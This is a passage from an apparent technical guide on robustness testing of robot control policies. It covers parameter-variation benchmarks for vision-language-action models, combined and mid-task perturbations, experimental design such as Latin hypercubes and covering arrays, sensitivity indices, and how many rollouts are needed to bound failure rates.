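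If the robot will never carry more than 30%, policy C is the better choice, even though it collapses at 40%. Relative loss is the easiest summary to misread because it favours weak policies. For example, a policy that passes 10% of rollouts at every level has a relative loss of zero. The safest practice is to publish the whole curve and choose in advance a summary that suits the intended use.

Performance curves also cross in real experiments. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, controllers trained with SAC balanced a pole slightly better than those trained with PPO when a small constant force was added to their commands, but failed sooner as the force grew.

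### Freezing the ranges and checking that the task is solvable

The area under the curve also depends on where the range ends. From 0 to 30% extra load, policy C scores 97.3% and policy D 87.0%, but extending the range to 50% puts D ahead. A developer who has seen the curves could pick the winner by choosing the range, so the tester has to fix the range before seeing the curves.

Wang and colleagues checked their levels on 156 simulated set-ups without running any policy, then froze the levels. For LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues stored the exact change for each of 107,000 rollouts in a file before testing. They also predicted in writing beforehand that changing the control rate would do little harm, and they kept the prediction on record after it proved wrong.

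The disturbance-injection study set its ranges so that most controllers succeeded at the low end and all failed at the high end. This makes the comparisons informative, because every curve extends to disturbances at which the controller fails. But the top of such a range depends on which controllers were tested, so it is a poor basis for an acceptance test.

The tester also needs a way to decide whether a changed task is still solvable. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) count a parameter value as feasible if an agent could reach a benchmark reward at that value with enough training. Testers can't train an agent indefinitely, so they look for a witness, a controller that demonstrably solves the changed task.

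When the fault rotated every command, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation. The replays succeeded about as often as they did without the fault, even at the highest level, so the task was still solvable.

Cui and colleagues used a scripted controller that followed the demonstrated path to check whether tasks could still be done after changes to the control rate, the robot's base and the table height. The controller's failure was weak evidence that a task had become impossible. It fell short in 30 cases, but in 29 of them at least one of the tested policies did reasonably well. They had first planned to drop the cases where it fell short, but kept them all because dropping them would have raised the average scores, most of all for the less robust policies.

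If a policy rarely succeeds at the nominal task, changing a parameter cannot lower its success rate much. Wang and colleagues therefore kept only the tasks on which their policy, GR00T N1.5, succeeded in at least 12 of 20 rollouts under unchanged conditions, which left four of 16 tasks. Two other policies succeeded in only one and two of 40 rollouts, so all of the study's robustness results come from GR00T N1.5.

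### Eleven changes to a robot's hardware

LIBERO-RIG, from October 2026, is the largest of these one-at-a-time studies. Cui and colleagues kept the LIBERO tasks the same and changed only the robot arm, its cameras and its mounting. They tested nine vision-language-action models at five levels of eleven properties, with 500 rollouts per condition and 881,500 in total. One model could attempt only one of the four suites, so the pooled figures cover the other eight models. With nothing changed, these eight succeeded in 93.2% of rollouts.

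| Property | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Success at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the main camera | 5° around the workspace | 20° | 50° | 44.8% |
| Direction of the main camera | 2° | 10° | 25° | 59.6% |
| Position of the robot's base | 1 cm, 2° | 5 cm, 10° | 15 cm, 25° | 69.2% |
| Direction of executed commands | 2° | 10° | 25° | 75.2% |
| Field of view | ±2° | ±8° | ±18° | 77.7% |
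| Control rate (normally 20 Hz) | 25 Hz | 50 Hz | 100 Hz | 78.6% |
| Table height | ±1 cm | ±4 cm | ±10 cm | 84.6% |
| Size of the gripper pads | ±5% | ±15% | ±25% | 84.6% |
| Mounting of the wrist camera | 1°, 2 mm | 4°, 10 mm | 15°, 30 mm | 89.0% |
| Strength of executed commands | ±5% | ±20% | ±50% | 90.8% |
| Noise in the reported arm position | 2 mm, 0.5° | 10 mm, 2° | 50 mm, 8° | 93.1% |

Averaged over all eleven properties, success dropped only slightly at level 1, to 91.4%, then fell to 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at levels 2 to 5. Cui and colleagues don't claim that any level matches the drift of real robots, and *SEAR* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, repeats that a level isn't equally severe for different properties. An engineer should therefore look up how many degrees or millimetres of change the controller tolerates and compare that with measurements from the actual robot.

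Those tolerances differ greatly between models, in ways a single robustness score would not show. At a required success rate of 80%, π0.5 tolerated a 15° twist of the main camera and X-VLA only 2°. For rotated commands, π0.5 tolerated 10°, while X-VLA passed even the highest level, 25°.

Excluding the control rate, the study has 304 curves, one for each combination of model, suite and property. Of these, 222 never rose, and some of the others recovered slightly after a drop. A tester looking for the largest tolerated variation should therefore take the last level before the first failure, even if a higher level passes again.

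Changing the control rate lowered success most at level 4, where the loop slowed to 5 Hz and success fell to 15.3%. The models had trained at 20 Hz, where the arm completes only about 17% of a requested movement before the next command arrives, so they learned to command larger movements than they needed. At 5 Hz the arm completes about 64%, so the same commands move it farther. In one replayed sequence, the hand travelled 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm.

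OpenVLA-OFT issues eight commands for each new image, so at a command rate of 5 Hz it moved for 1.6 s between images. When Cui and colleagues gave it a new image every 0.4 s, its success rate rose from 10% to 80% of the nominal rate. Giving it four times as long to finish instead raised the success rate to only 21% of nominal.

The score leaves out delay. In a pilot run, a 400 ms delay cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%, but software that waits for the arm to settle before planning again removes the problem. That is a fair reason to leave delay out when comparing models. An acceptance test has to include it, because the test covers the whole system and the installed software may not wait. Waiting also works only if the objects stay still, as they do in LIBERO.

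### Faults that the camera cannot see

Noise in the arm's reported position barely reduced performance, even at 5 cm. The model receives this position as an input, but the camera images also show the arm. The low-level controller, which turns the model's commands into joint movements, still had the true position, so the arm moved correctly.

Cui and colleagues then fed the same noise to the low-level controller, which made the arm move incorrectly. With 2 cm of noise, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one suite fell to 47%, compared with 96% when only the model received it. A faulty joint sensor would usually give false readings to both the model and the controller, so the benchmark's version understates the effect of a real fault.

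NORA and MolmoAct never receive the reported position, so their perfect scores for this fault are not evidence of robustness. X-VLA relies on it and fell from 97.6% to 77.7% at the highest level.

Averaged over the five levels, the version of OpenVLA-OFT retrained on LIBERO-Plus had a success rate 17 percentage points higher than the original when the main camera was turned, and 20 points higher when it was moved. But with rotated commands it succeeded in 66.3% of rollouts, compared with 67.3% for the original. The retraining included correct movements seen from unfamiliar views, but no examples of an arm moving in a slightly wrong direction.

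*safe-control-gym* shows the same limit on a much simpler system, a cart with a pole. A policy trained against disturbances to its commands tolerated noise in those commands but was less robust to a changed pole length.

The form of the commands seems to matter as well. Most of the models output a movement relative to the arm's current position, such as 2 cm to the left. X-VLA outputs a target position instead, and it still succeeded in 96.8% of rollouts when its commands were rotated. If every movement is rotated by 10°, the arm misses by about 17% of the distance. With a fixed target, the next movement covers the remaining gap and leaves 17% of that, or 3% of the original distance. With relative movements, the error remains until the model corrects it using a new image.

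This explanation is plausible but unproven, because X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training data and in how many commands it issues at a time. The target positions did not appear to help when the main camera moved, and X-VLA averaged 29.5% in that condition. It ranked sixth of the eight models overall.

### Perturbing other parts of the loop

*LIBERO-MOR*, from November 2026, covers more of the control loop with fewer levels. It applies 22 perturbations to the images, the instruction, the reported arm state, the commands or the scene, at three levels each. Seven models completed 93,800 rollouts. Their success rates were 79% to 97% without perturbations and fell to averages of 40% to 63% with them.

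A delay of five steps left every model with less than half of its clean success, but other weaknesses were specific to a few models. One irrelevant clause in the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5% and AVA-VLA to 1.5%, while the other five kept at least 60% of their clean success. The strongest "ambiguous instruction" is not a fair test, because it removes most of the words needed to identify the object.

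The size of the losses is doubtful. π0.5 succeeded in 97% of clean rollouts, but in no more than 76% under any perturbation at the mildest level. With light JPEG compression (quality 90), it succeeded in 74.5%. Yet with five irrelevant objects on the table, it succeeded in 93%. Such similar losses from so many slight changes suggest that something else differed between the clean and perturbed runs. Failing every rollout in one of the four suites would lower the success rate by about as much.

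Running the perturbation code with the size of the change set to zero would be a simple control that could settle this. LIBERO-RIG contains a similar check. NORA doesn't use the wrist camera, so moving that camera should have changed nothing, but 30 of 2,000 outcomes differed from the nominal ones. Cui and colleagues therefore don't interpret differences that small.

The two benchmarks also give different results for noise in the reported arm position. In LIBERO-MOR, noise of 1 cm and 5° cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 92.5% to 52%, but in LIBERO-RIG the same model succeeded in 94.7% of rollouts with larger noise of 5 cm and 8°. Both describe the noise as changing only the model's input. Until someone explains the difference, the finding that this noise is harmless should be applied only to LIBERO-RIG's set-up.

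The earlier 2022 disturbance-injection study shows that the timing of a disturbance matters as well as its size and location. It tested four algorithms on a cart with a pole, adding disturbances of several shapes to the measurements, the commands or the motion. A brief jump in the measurements had little effect even when very large, but a repeating sawtooth error in them quickly reduced the return to nearly zero. The policies had no camera, so a lasting measurement error left them with no correct information about the pole.

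## Varying several parameters together

Varying one parameter at a time keeps all the others at their nominal values, but real machines rarely operate under those conditions. A robot with worn motors may also be carrying a heavy load across a slippery floor.

The cart with K = 2 is stable as long as k × K × T stays below about 1.57. On the nominal plant the product is 0.2. A motor four times as strong raises it to 0.8, and so does a delay four times as long, so the cart passes both tests. With both changes, the product is 3.2 and the swings grow. The table gives the product for sixteen plants.

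| Delay | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 s | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 (unstable) |
| 0.3 s | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 (unstable) | 2.4 (unstable) |
| 0.4 s | 0.8 | 1.6 (unstable) | 2.4 (unstable) | 3.2 (unstable) |

Single-parameter tests cover only the top row and the left column, where every plant is stable. If k and T were equally likely to take any value in these ranges, 28% of the plants would be unstable.

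Two parameters interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. An interaction can also offset a harmful change. A delay of 0.8 s makes the nominal cart unstable, but halving the motor's strength brings the product of gain and delay back down to 0.8 and makes the cart stable again.

A test of combined changes reveals an interaction only if the controller passes each change alone. In *Learning Robust Control Policies for Inverted Pose on Miniature Blimp Robots*, Yang, Hong and Zhang (2026) trained a policy to turn a small blimp upside down and hold it there. They varied the ballast, its position and the motor strength, first singly and then in five combinations. The classical baseline passed at four of five motor strengths but failed all five combinations, while the learned policy passed all five combinations.

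Every combination included a ballast weight or position at which the baseline had already failed when only that parameter was changed, so its failures don't show that the parameters interact. The learned policy's successes are more informative, although none of the combinations used the lightest ballast it could handle or the lowest position.

### Ways of covering the combinations

LIBERO-RIG, the benchmark of hardware changes from the previous section, has eleven properties with five levels each. The table shows how many plants different ways of testing such a set would require.

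| Design | Plants to test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 56, including the nominal plant | failures that need two or more changes |
| Full grid | 48,828,125 | failures between the grid values |
| Corners only | 2,048 | failures inside the range |
| Random sampling | any number | rare combinations |
| Latin hypercube | any number | rare combinations, and whole regions if the points line up |
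| Covering array for pairs | a few dozen | failures that need three or more particular values |

At LIBERO-RIG's 500 rollouts per condition, the full grid would take more than 24 billion. Gundy-Burlet, Schumann and colleagues note in *Parametric Analysis of a Hover Test Vehicle* that engineers generally validate large aerospace systems only near the expected operating points, partly because the parameter space is so large.

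Testing one parameter at a time leaves most of the parameter space untested. Saltelli (2016) puts the untested share at 99.75% for ten parameters. If the ranges form a ten-dimensional cube, all the single-parameter tests lie inside the largest sphere that fits in it, which fills only 0.25% of the cube's volume. The tests provide no direct evidence about the remaining volume, so they don't show whether a controller would fail there.

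Corner tests set every parameter to its minimum or maximum. They are enough to find the worst case if performance only worsens or only improves as each parameter rises. The cart's stability behaves this way. Corner tests can miss a resonance, though. A robot arm might shake only with a medium load, because the arm's natural frequency with that load matches the control loop's.

Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems*, tested controllers that damp vibration in a simulated car powertrain. They varied eight parameters: two masses, three damping coefficients, the backlash and two target values. Setting each parameter to its minimum or maximum gives 256 combinations, and they reported results for three of them. The table shows the size of the tracking error, so lower is better. Both learned policies add a correction to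 the linear controller.

| Controller | Nominal plant | Corner 1 | Corner 2 | Corner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear controller alone | 0.59 | 1.49 | 3.35 | 1.50 |
| With a policy trained on all variations at once | 0.88 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 1.77 |
| With a policy trained on variations added in stages | 0.72 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 1.38 |

The linear controller almost matched the best result at corner 1 but came close to instability at corner 2. Corners 2 and 3 have the same backlash, body mass and targets, and differ only in the actuator's mass and two damping coefficients, yet the linear controller's error was more than twice as large at corner 2 as at corner 3. Because the results vary this much, little can be inferred from these three corners about the other 253.

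Yonezawa and colleagues also tested 100 randomly drawn plants. The policy trained in stages had the best average, and no loop diverged. But random draws seldom land near a corner of the parameter space. With eight parameters, the chance that one draw puts all of them in the worst fifth of their ranges is about 1 in 390,000.

A Latin hypercube spreads a limited number of tests more evenly. For 100 tests, the tester divides each parameter's range into 100 equal slices and uses every slice exactly once. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025) explains that this estimates the average result more precisely than simple random sampling, provided the result consistently rises or falls as each parameter increases. The review also warns that the tests in a randomly generated Latin hypercube can cluster along diagonals and leave large regions empty.

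For the cart, a four-test Latin hypercube could pair k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 with delays of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 s. This design uses every value once, but all four plants are stable, so it misses the six unstable plants among the sixteen in the table. *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (2022) describes improved versions, including maximin designs, which maximize the distance between the closest points, and orthogonal designs, which remove the correlation between parameters.

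Testers can also check a random sample for such correlations. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) tested a box-handling policy on boxes of random size and mass. The sample was enlarged until the correlations between mass and the three dimensions were all below 0.05, which took 1,000 boxes. The policy succeeded with 94.1% of them. Mass had almost no correlation with success (−0.08) but a moderate one with the time taken (0.39), so heavier boxes slowed the robot but seldom made it fail.

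Covering arrays, which come from software testing, are sets of tests in which every combination of values for any two parameters, or any three, appears at least once. NIST (2016), the US standards institute, reports that one or two parameters cause most software failures and that no known failure has involved more than six.

That rule may not hold for control loops, where many small changes can add up. Policy B, the cart's fast controller with K = 11, tolerates a gain increase of 43%. Seven components that each raised the gain by 5% would leave the loop stable, but an eighth would bring the total increase to 48% and make the loop unstable.

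### Parameters that depend on each other

All these designs treat the parameters as independent, but some combinations can't occur. Adding ballast to the blimp changes both its total mass and its centre of gravity, so varying the two independently would create blimps that nobody could build. Yang and colleagues instead varied the ballast and its position, and calculated the centre of gravity from them. Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, in *Figures of Merit for Control Verification*, add explicit constraints to exclude impossible plants, such as one with a negative mass.

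Dependence between parameters can also make bad combinations more common than they would be under independent sampling. Cold weather thickens grease and weakens batteries, so high friction and weak motors tend to occur together. The tester can account for this by sampling the causes, such as temperature, battery charge and load, and calculating the plant's parameters from each sample.

### The same starts under single and combined variations

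*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) measured how well tests of single variations predict the results of combining them. Its benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, uses the 40 LIBERO robot-arm tasks with ten starting states each, for 400 starts in all. It applies six variations: camera position, lighting, the arm's starting pose, image quality, errors in carrying out commands, and the wording of the instruction.

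Each policy runs from every start seven times at each severity level, once under each of the six variations and once under all six together. The combined run uses the same values as the six single runs. The study has 62,400 rollouts across six policies and three severity levels, including a set of unperturbed runs.

Sawada and Kasahara compare three success rates:

S_indep = S₁ × S₂ × S₃ × S₄ × S₅ × S₆

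S_conj = share of starts that pass all six single-variation runs

S_sim = share of starts that pass with all six variations at once

S₁ to S₆ are the success rates under each variation alone, so S_indep is the expected value of S_conj if the variations caused failures independently. The example below, adapted from one in the paper, has six starts. The table omits three variations under which every start passes.

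| Start | Lighting | Starting pose | Wording | All single runs | All six at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 4 | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 5 | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| 6 | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Three variations have a success rate of 5/6 and three have a rate of 1, so S_indep is (5/6)³, or 58%. S_conj is 50%, because each failure occurs from a different start. If all three failures had occurred from the same start, S_conj would have been 83% with the same single-variation rates, so a tester can't work out from those rates alone how many starts succeed under every variation.

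S_sim is also 50%, but a third of the starts changed outcome. Start 3 is a new failure, because it passed every single-parameter run and failed the combination, and start 4 is an unexpected success. The two cancel in the average, so S_sim alone would suggest that combining the variations did no extra harm.

The real policies showed the same pattern. In the table, the net change is S_sim minus S_conj.

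| Policy and severity | New failures | Unexpected successes | Starts that changed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75% | 8.75% | 18.5% | −1.0 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.5% | 13.75% | 27.25% | +0.25 points |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5% | 12.5% | 29.0% | −4.0 points |
| π0.5, medium | 20.25% | 13.25% | 33.5% | −7.0 points |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75% | 11.75% | 34.5% | −11.0 points |

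UniVLA's 29.0% is the largest share of changed starts among the cases with no statistically significant net change. VLA-JEPA had the largest share overall, 34.5%, and in that case the combination clearly did extra harm. Even at the mild level, three quarters of VLA-JEPA's failures under the combination were on starts where it had succeeded under each variation alone.

Some of these changes may be due to chance. Three of the policies, including π0.5 and VLA-JEPA, choose their commands partly at random, so a start can pass one run and fail an identical one. Suppose a start has a 95% chance of passing under each condition. It will fail at least one of the six single runs 26% of the time, and will then usually pass the combined run and count as an unexpected success.

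Luck of this kind produces few new failures. If a start had the same chance of passing in all seven conditions, it would become a new failure at most 5.7% of the time, whatever that chance was. All the rates in the table are higher, so the combinations did cause failures that the single variations had not. The unexpected successes of the random policies are less certain. Sawada and Kasahara repeated these policies' tests with a new seed, and the rates changed by less than 3 points, but luck would also produce stable rates. A stronger check would be to run the same condition twice and count the starts whose outcome changed.

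PredVLA almost always failed when the instruction was reworded and passed at most 1.2% of the combined runs, so its results don't show how the variations interact. Because the combined runs apply all six variations at once, they also don't show which of them caused a new failure. A tester can look for the cause by rerunning the new failures with one variation removed at a time.

### Changes during a run

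In most of these tests the changed parameters stay fixed for the whole rollout, but a real load can shift or a camera can be knocked halfway through a task. A control loop that is stable at every fixed value of a parameter can become unstable when the value keeps changing. A child on a swing uses this effect. The swing would come to rest if the child's weight stayed at any fixed height, but it goes higher when the child rhythmically raises and lowers their weight.

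*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests single changes during a task, using 8,000 pairs of rollouts with robot arms. The two rollouts in a pair start identically and execute the same commands until the gripper first comes within 18 cm of a chosen object. Then one continues undisturbed and the other undergoes one of eight kinds of lasting change: the target moves, its destination moves, the camera shifts, the lighting changes, the colours change, image noise begins, irrelevant objects appear, or an obstacle appears.

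The change lowered the success rate of all fourteen policies, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The best policy, MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, but only because it succeeded in so few of the undisturbed rollouts (26.1%), and it lost 56.1% of those successes. Moving the target hurt performance most for eleven of the fourteen policies.

These losses are approximate measures of how well the policies react. In 3 to 12% of pairs, the gripper never got close enough to trigger the change, which makes the average loss smaller. Automatic checks ruled out objects that were out of reach or out of sight, but nobody has confirmed that every changed task can still be completed, and any impossible tasks would make the average loss larger.

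Many of these policies choose a sequence of commands before they receive a new image, so after a change they keep executing commands chosen for the old scene. The six policies with detailed records averaged 2 to 7.5 such commands. To test whether requesting images more often would help, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of commands between images on 800 of the pairs. The table shows success rates in per cent for three of the four policies.

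| Commands per image | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, undisturbed | 21.9 | 40.0 | 52.4 | 57.6 | 60.4 |
| X-VLA, with a change | 10.8 | 19.0 | 29.5 | 34.6 | 39.2 |
| π0.5, undisturbed | 74.1 | 77.2 | 80.0 | – | – |
| π0.5, with a change | 61.1 | 64.1 | 67.2 | – | – |
| Fast-WAM, undisturbed | 38.2 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 46.8 | 43.9 |
| Fast-WAM, with a change | 18.2 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 26.4 | 25.9 |

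X-VLA and π0.5 performed worse with more frequent images, whether or not other parameters were changed. X-VLA also predicted shorter sequences when images were more frequent, so its drop in performance may not be due to image frequency. π0.5 and Fast-WAM predicted sequences of fixed length, and neither performed best with the most frequent images.

A change in the middle of a task can also be easier to handle than the same change from the start. With the camera shifted from the start, X-VLA succeeded in 1.3% of rollouts, compared with 12.4% when the shift came during the task and 68.2% with no shift. The figures for π0.5 were 51.3%, 55.3% and 79.5%. A policy that begins with the familiar view has often reached the object before the view changes. When Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the shift for X-VLA, the advantage of the later change was 15.7 points at quarter strength, 22.1 at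 half strength and 11.1 at full strength, so testing only the smallest and largest shifts would have missed the peak.

The timing of the camera shift still mattered in individual cases. Across three policies, 84 cases succeeded both with the original view and with the view shifted from the start, but failed when the view shifted during the task. In 13 of these, the policy executed no outdated commands after the shift, so slow feedback can't explain all the failures.

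A test for a real machine should therefore include changes at the start and at several moments during the task. LIBERO-MAX covers only single, sudden changes to the scene or the images. A tester worried about a slowly overheating motor or a load that slides back and forth has to add those cases.

### Presenting results over many parameters

A failure map plots two parameters against each other and marks where the controller fails. The table of the cart's sixteen plants is a failure map for motor strength and delay. The boundary between success and failure runs diagonally, so the limit on each parameter has to depend on the value of the other.

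Eleven parameters form 55 pairs. A map that varies one pair and holds the other nine parameters at their nominal values misses failures that occur only when a third parameter also changes. An alternative is to vary all eleven at random and plot every tested plant on each of the 55 maps. Failures that cluster in one corner of a map then suggest that the map's two parameters interact.

Sensitivity indices reduce the results to a few numbers per parameter. *A Framework for Approximating Perturbed Optimal Control Problems* (2024) describes three kinds of Sobol index. The main index is the share of the result's variance that one parameter explains by itself. The interaction index is the share due to a combination of parameters, and the total index adds a parameter's main index to all its interactions. For the cart, when motor strength k ranges from 1 to 4 and delay T from 0.1 to 0.4 s, each parameter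 explains 31% of the variance in whether the loop is stable, and their interaction explains the other 38%.

A parameter is safe to ignore only if its total index is small, because one with a main index of zero can still matter in combination with others. The indices are also a poor measure of rare failures, because a combination of values that causes one failure in 10,000 runs hardly affects the variance, however dangerous that failure is.

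*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) says the standard calculation takes N(2D + 2) runs, where D is the number of parameters and N is a sample size that the tester chooses. With eleven parameters and N = 1,000, that is 24,000 runs. Another method needs fewer runs. It measures how steeply the result changes with each parameter and uses the slopes to calculate upper limits for the indices. This method needs a continuous result, such as tracking error, because a pass-or-fail result has no slope except at the boundary between passing and failing.

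The indices describe a particular closed loop, so they can change with the controller. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, the friction-like damping on the cart of a cart-pendulum system ranked fifth in importance with a controller trained on a linear model, but ninth with one trained on a more faithful model. The linear model left this damping out, so the ranking helped explain why the first controller failed in the laboratory. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) ranked the parameters of a similar plant with the controller switched off. Such a ranking describes how the pendulum falls, and the order may differ once a controller is holding it up.

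The most useful result for an operator is often a region of parameter values in which the controller passes. Crespo and colleagues start with a box around the nominal plant, with each side proportional to the uncertainty in that parameter. They use an optimisation program to search for the nearest failing plant, and enlarge the box until it touches that plant. For the cart, if the box grows by the same factor in motor strength and delay, it touches the stability limit at 2.8 times their nominal values. An operator can accept any motor up to 2.8 times nominal strength with any delay up to 0.28 s, although the cart could tolerate 7.9 times either nominal value if the other stayed nominal.

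The size of the box gives a single number for comparing controllers, and the plant where the box touches the limit shows the designer which combination of parameter values to work on. Gibson, Annaswamy and Crespo used such boxes to measure how much robustness an adaptive part added to a flight controller. Searching for the box doesn't take more effort as failures become rarer, whereas random sampling does. But if the search misses the nearest failing plant, the box is too large and contains failures, so Crespo and colleagues suggest testing a few points inside it and restarting the search from any that fail.

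## How many runs are enough

Every pass rate comes from a limited number of rollouts, and another set would give a slightly different rate. How many rollouts a tester needs depends on what varies between runs and what the tester wants to claim.

### Three sources of chance

Test results can vary with up to three sources of randomness. The test seed sets the starting state and the noise in one rollout. The tester may also draw the plant's parameters at random. The training seed sets the network's initial weights and the random choices made during training, so it determines which policy is tested.

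| Claim | What the tester must redraw |
|---|---|
| This policy works on this plant | test seed |
| This policy works across a range of plants | test seed and plant parameters |
| This training method produces policies that work | training seed, plus whatever the claim covers of the other two |

If a policy always passes on some plants and always fails on others, ten rollouts on each of ten plants give no more information than one rollout on each. A tester with time for 100 rollouts should therefore draw 100 plants and run one rollout on each.

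Even careful studies often cover only the first two sources. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) reports one of the most thorough evaluations of robot policies so far, but notes that its uncertainty estimates describe the tested checkpoints and leave out the randomness of training. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) also leaves out this randomness, along with the uncertainty from choosing which checkpoint to test.

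In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs with the algorithm PPO failed. A study that trained PPO only three times on this task would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no failures.

### Runs without a failure

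Suppose a policy fails each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all passed | Failure probability is at most |
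|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 20 runs, the limit is close to 3/n. The first row explains why so many controllers passed all five of ControlHarbor's visible seeds and then failed on the held-out ones.

The tester has to choose the number of runs, n, before starting. A developer who sees a failure in run 250, blames bad luck and starts again with new seeds is no longer running the same test. A policy that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 299 runs without a failure, but over ten attempts it has a 40% chance of passing at least once. If the tester wants to allow for one failure, they have to state that in the plan, and showing a failure rate below 1% takes 473 runs.

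Published limits follow slightly different conventions. After 20 passes in 20 runs, the formula gives a pass rate of at least 86.1%, whereas *Physical AI* gives 83.2% because it uses the lower end of a two-sided interval, which leaves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction.

On hardware, scoring mistakes limit how low a failure rate a test can establish. A second group of people at the Toyota Research Institute rescored about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts and disagreed with the first group about success in 2.3% of the rescored rollouts. With that error rate, 299 recorded passes can't establish a failure rate below 1%.

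### Runs with some failures

When some runs fail, the tester can calculate a range of pass rates that fit the result. The Wilson interval works well with small samples:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed pass rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), has zero width when every run passes, so ten passes in ten runs would wrongly imply that the policy never fails.

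*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the Wilson interval for every possible result out of ten runs. Eight passes are compatible with a true pass rate between 49% and 94%, and ten passes with any rate above 72%. ControlHarbor requires at least 36 passes in 40 rollouts, or 90%, but a controller that passes exactly 36 still has a wide interval, from 77% to 96%. A controller whose true pass rate is exactly 90% would reach 36 passes only 63% of the time.

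The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) covers 113 papers on robot hands, 89 of which report experiments on real robots. Nineteen of those 89 do not state how many runs they used. Among the papers that give a number of runs for each task or condition, the most common number is ten. The survey recommends about 100 runs to estimate a single pass rate to within 10 percentage points. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, also recommends about 100 runs for drawing conclusions about individual tasks.

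To plan a test without any guess about the pass rate, the tester can use a formula that holds for every true value:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent runs are enough to put the measured failure rate within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, an error of at most 0.05 takes 738 runs, and an error of at most 0.01 takes 18,445. The formula is conservative, since about 380 runs give a 95% Wilson interval no wider than 5 points either way. Showing at the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, far fewer than measuring the rate to within 1 point, so the tester should decide which of the two the pass condition needs.

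### Why the number of parameters doesn't matter

None of these formulas contains the number of parameters that vary. A tester who draws eleven parameters at random needs no more runs than one who draws a single parameter, because each run still yields only a pass or a failure. A full grid, by contrast, needs more runs with every parameter added.

Stengel and Ryan (1989), in *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems*, proposed describing a control loop by its probability of instability. They estimated this probability by Monte Carlo analysis, drawing the plant's parameters at random many times and counting how many of the resulting loops were unstable. For a linear loop, each stability check is a short calculation and needs no rollout.

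At that point Stengel and Ryan still tied the number of samples to the number of parameters. They reasoned that it would take over 10 billion samples to match a grid with ten levels for each of ten parameters, and that 10,000 samples were equivalent to less than a grid with three levels. That comparison is fair for covering the parameter space but not for estimating a probability. They listed confidence levels for small samples as work still to do. *Stochastic robustness of linear time-invariant control systems* (Stengel and Ryan, 1991) then supplied confidence intervals. *A monte carlo approach to the analysis of control system robustness* (Ray and Stengel, 1993) extended the method from stability to performance, with a flexible robot arm as the example.

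Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1996), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, derived the number of samples needed for any chosen accuracy and confidence, and showed that it could be much smaller than classical results suggested. The count for clean runs also applies to a continuous measure such as tracking error. If the largest error on 299 randomly drawn plants is 8 cm, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of plants have a larger error. This result doesn't limit how large those errors can be, and finding out takes a deliberate search.

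These results hold only for the distribution that the tester sampled. In one example, Stengel and Ryan varied the actuator strength of Doyle's plant, whose optimal controller has almost no stability margin. With a bell-shaped distribution, one loop was unstable in 33% of draws. With a uniform distribution over the range used to set the bell curve's centre and width, the same loop was unstable in 1% of draws, because the uniform distribution has no tails outside that range.

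In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu argue for the uniform distribution when the engineer knows only a parameter's range. They assume that each parameter stays inside its range.

### Comparing two policies

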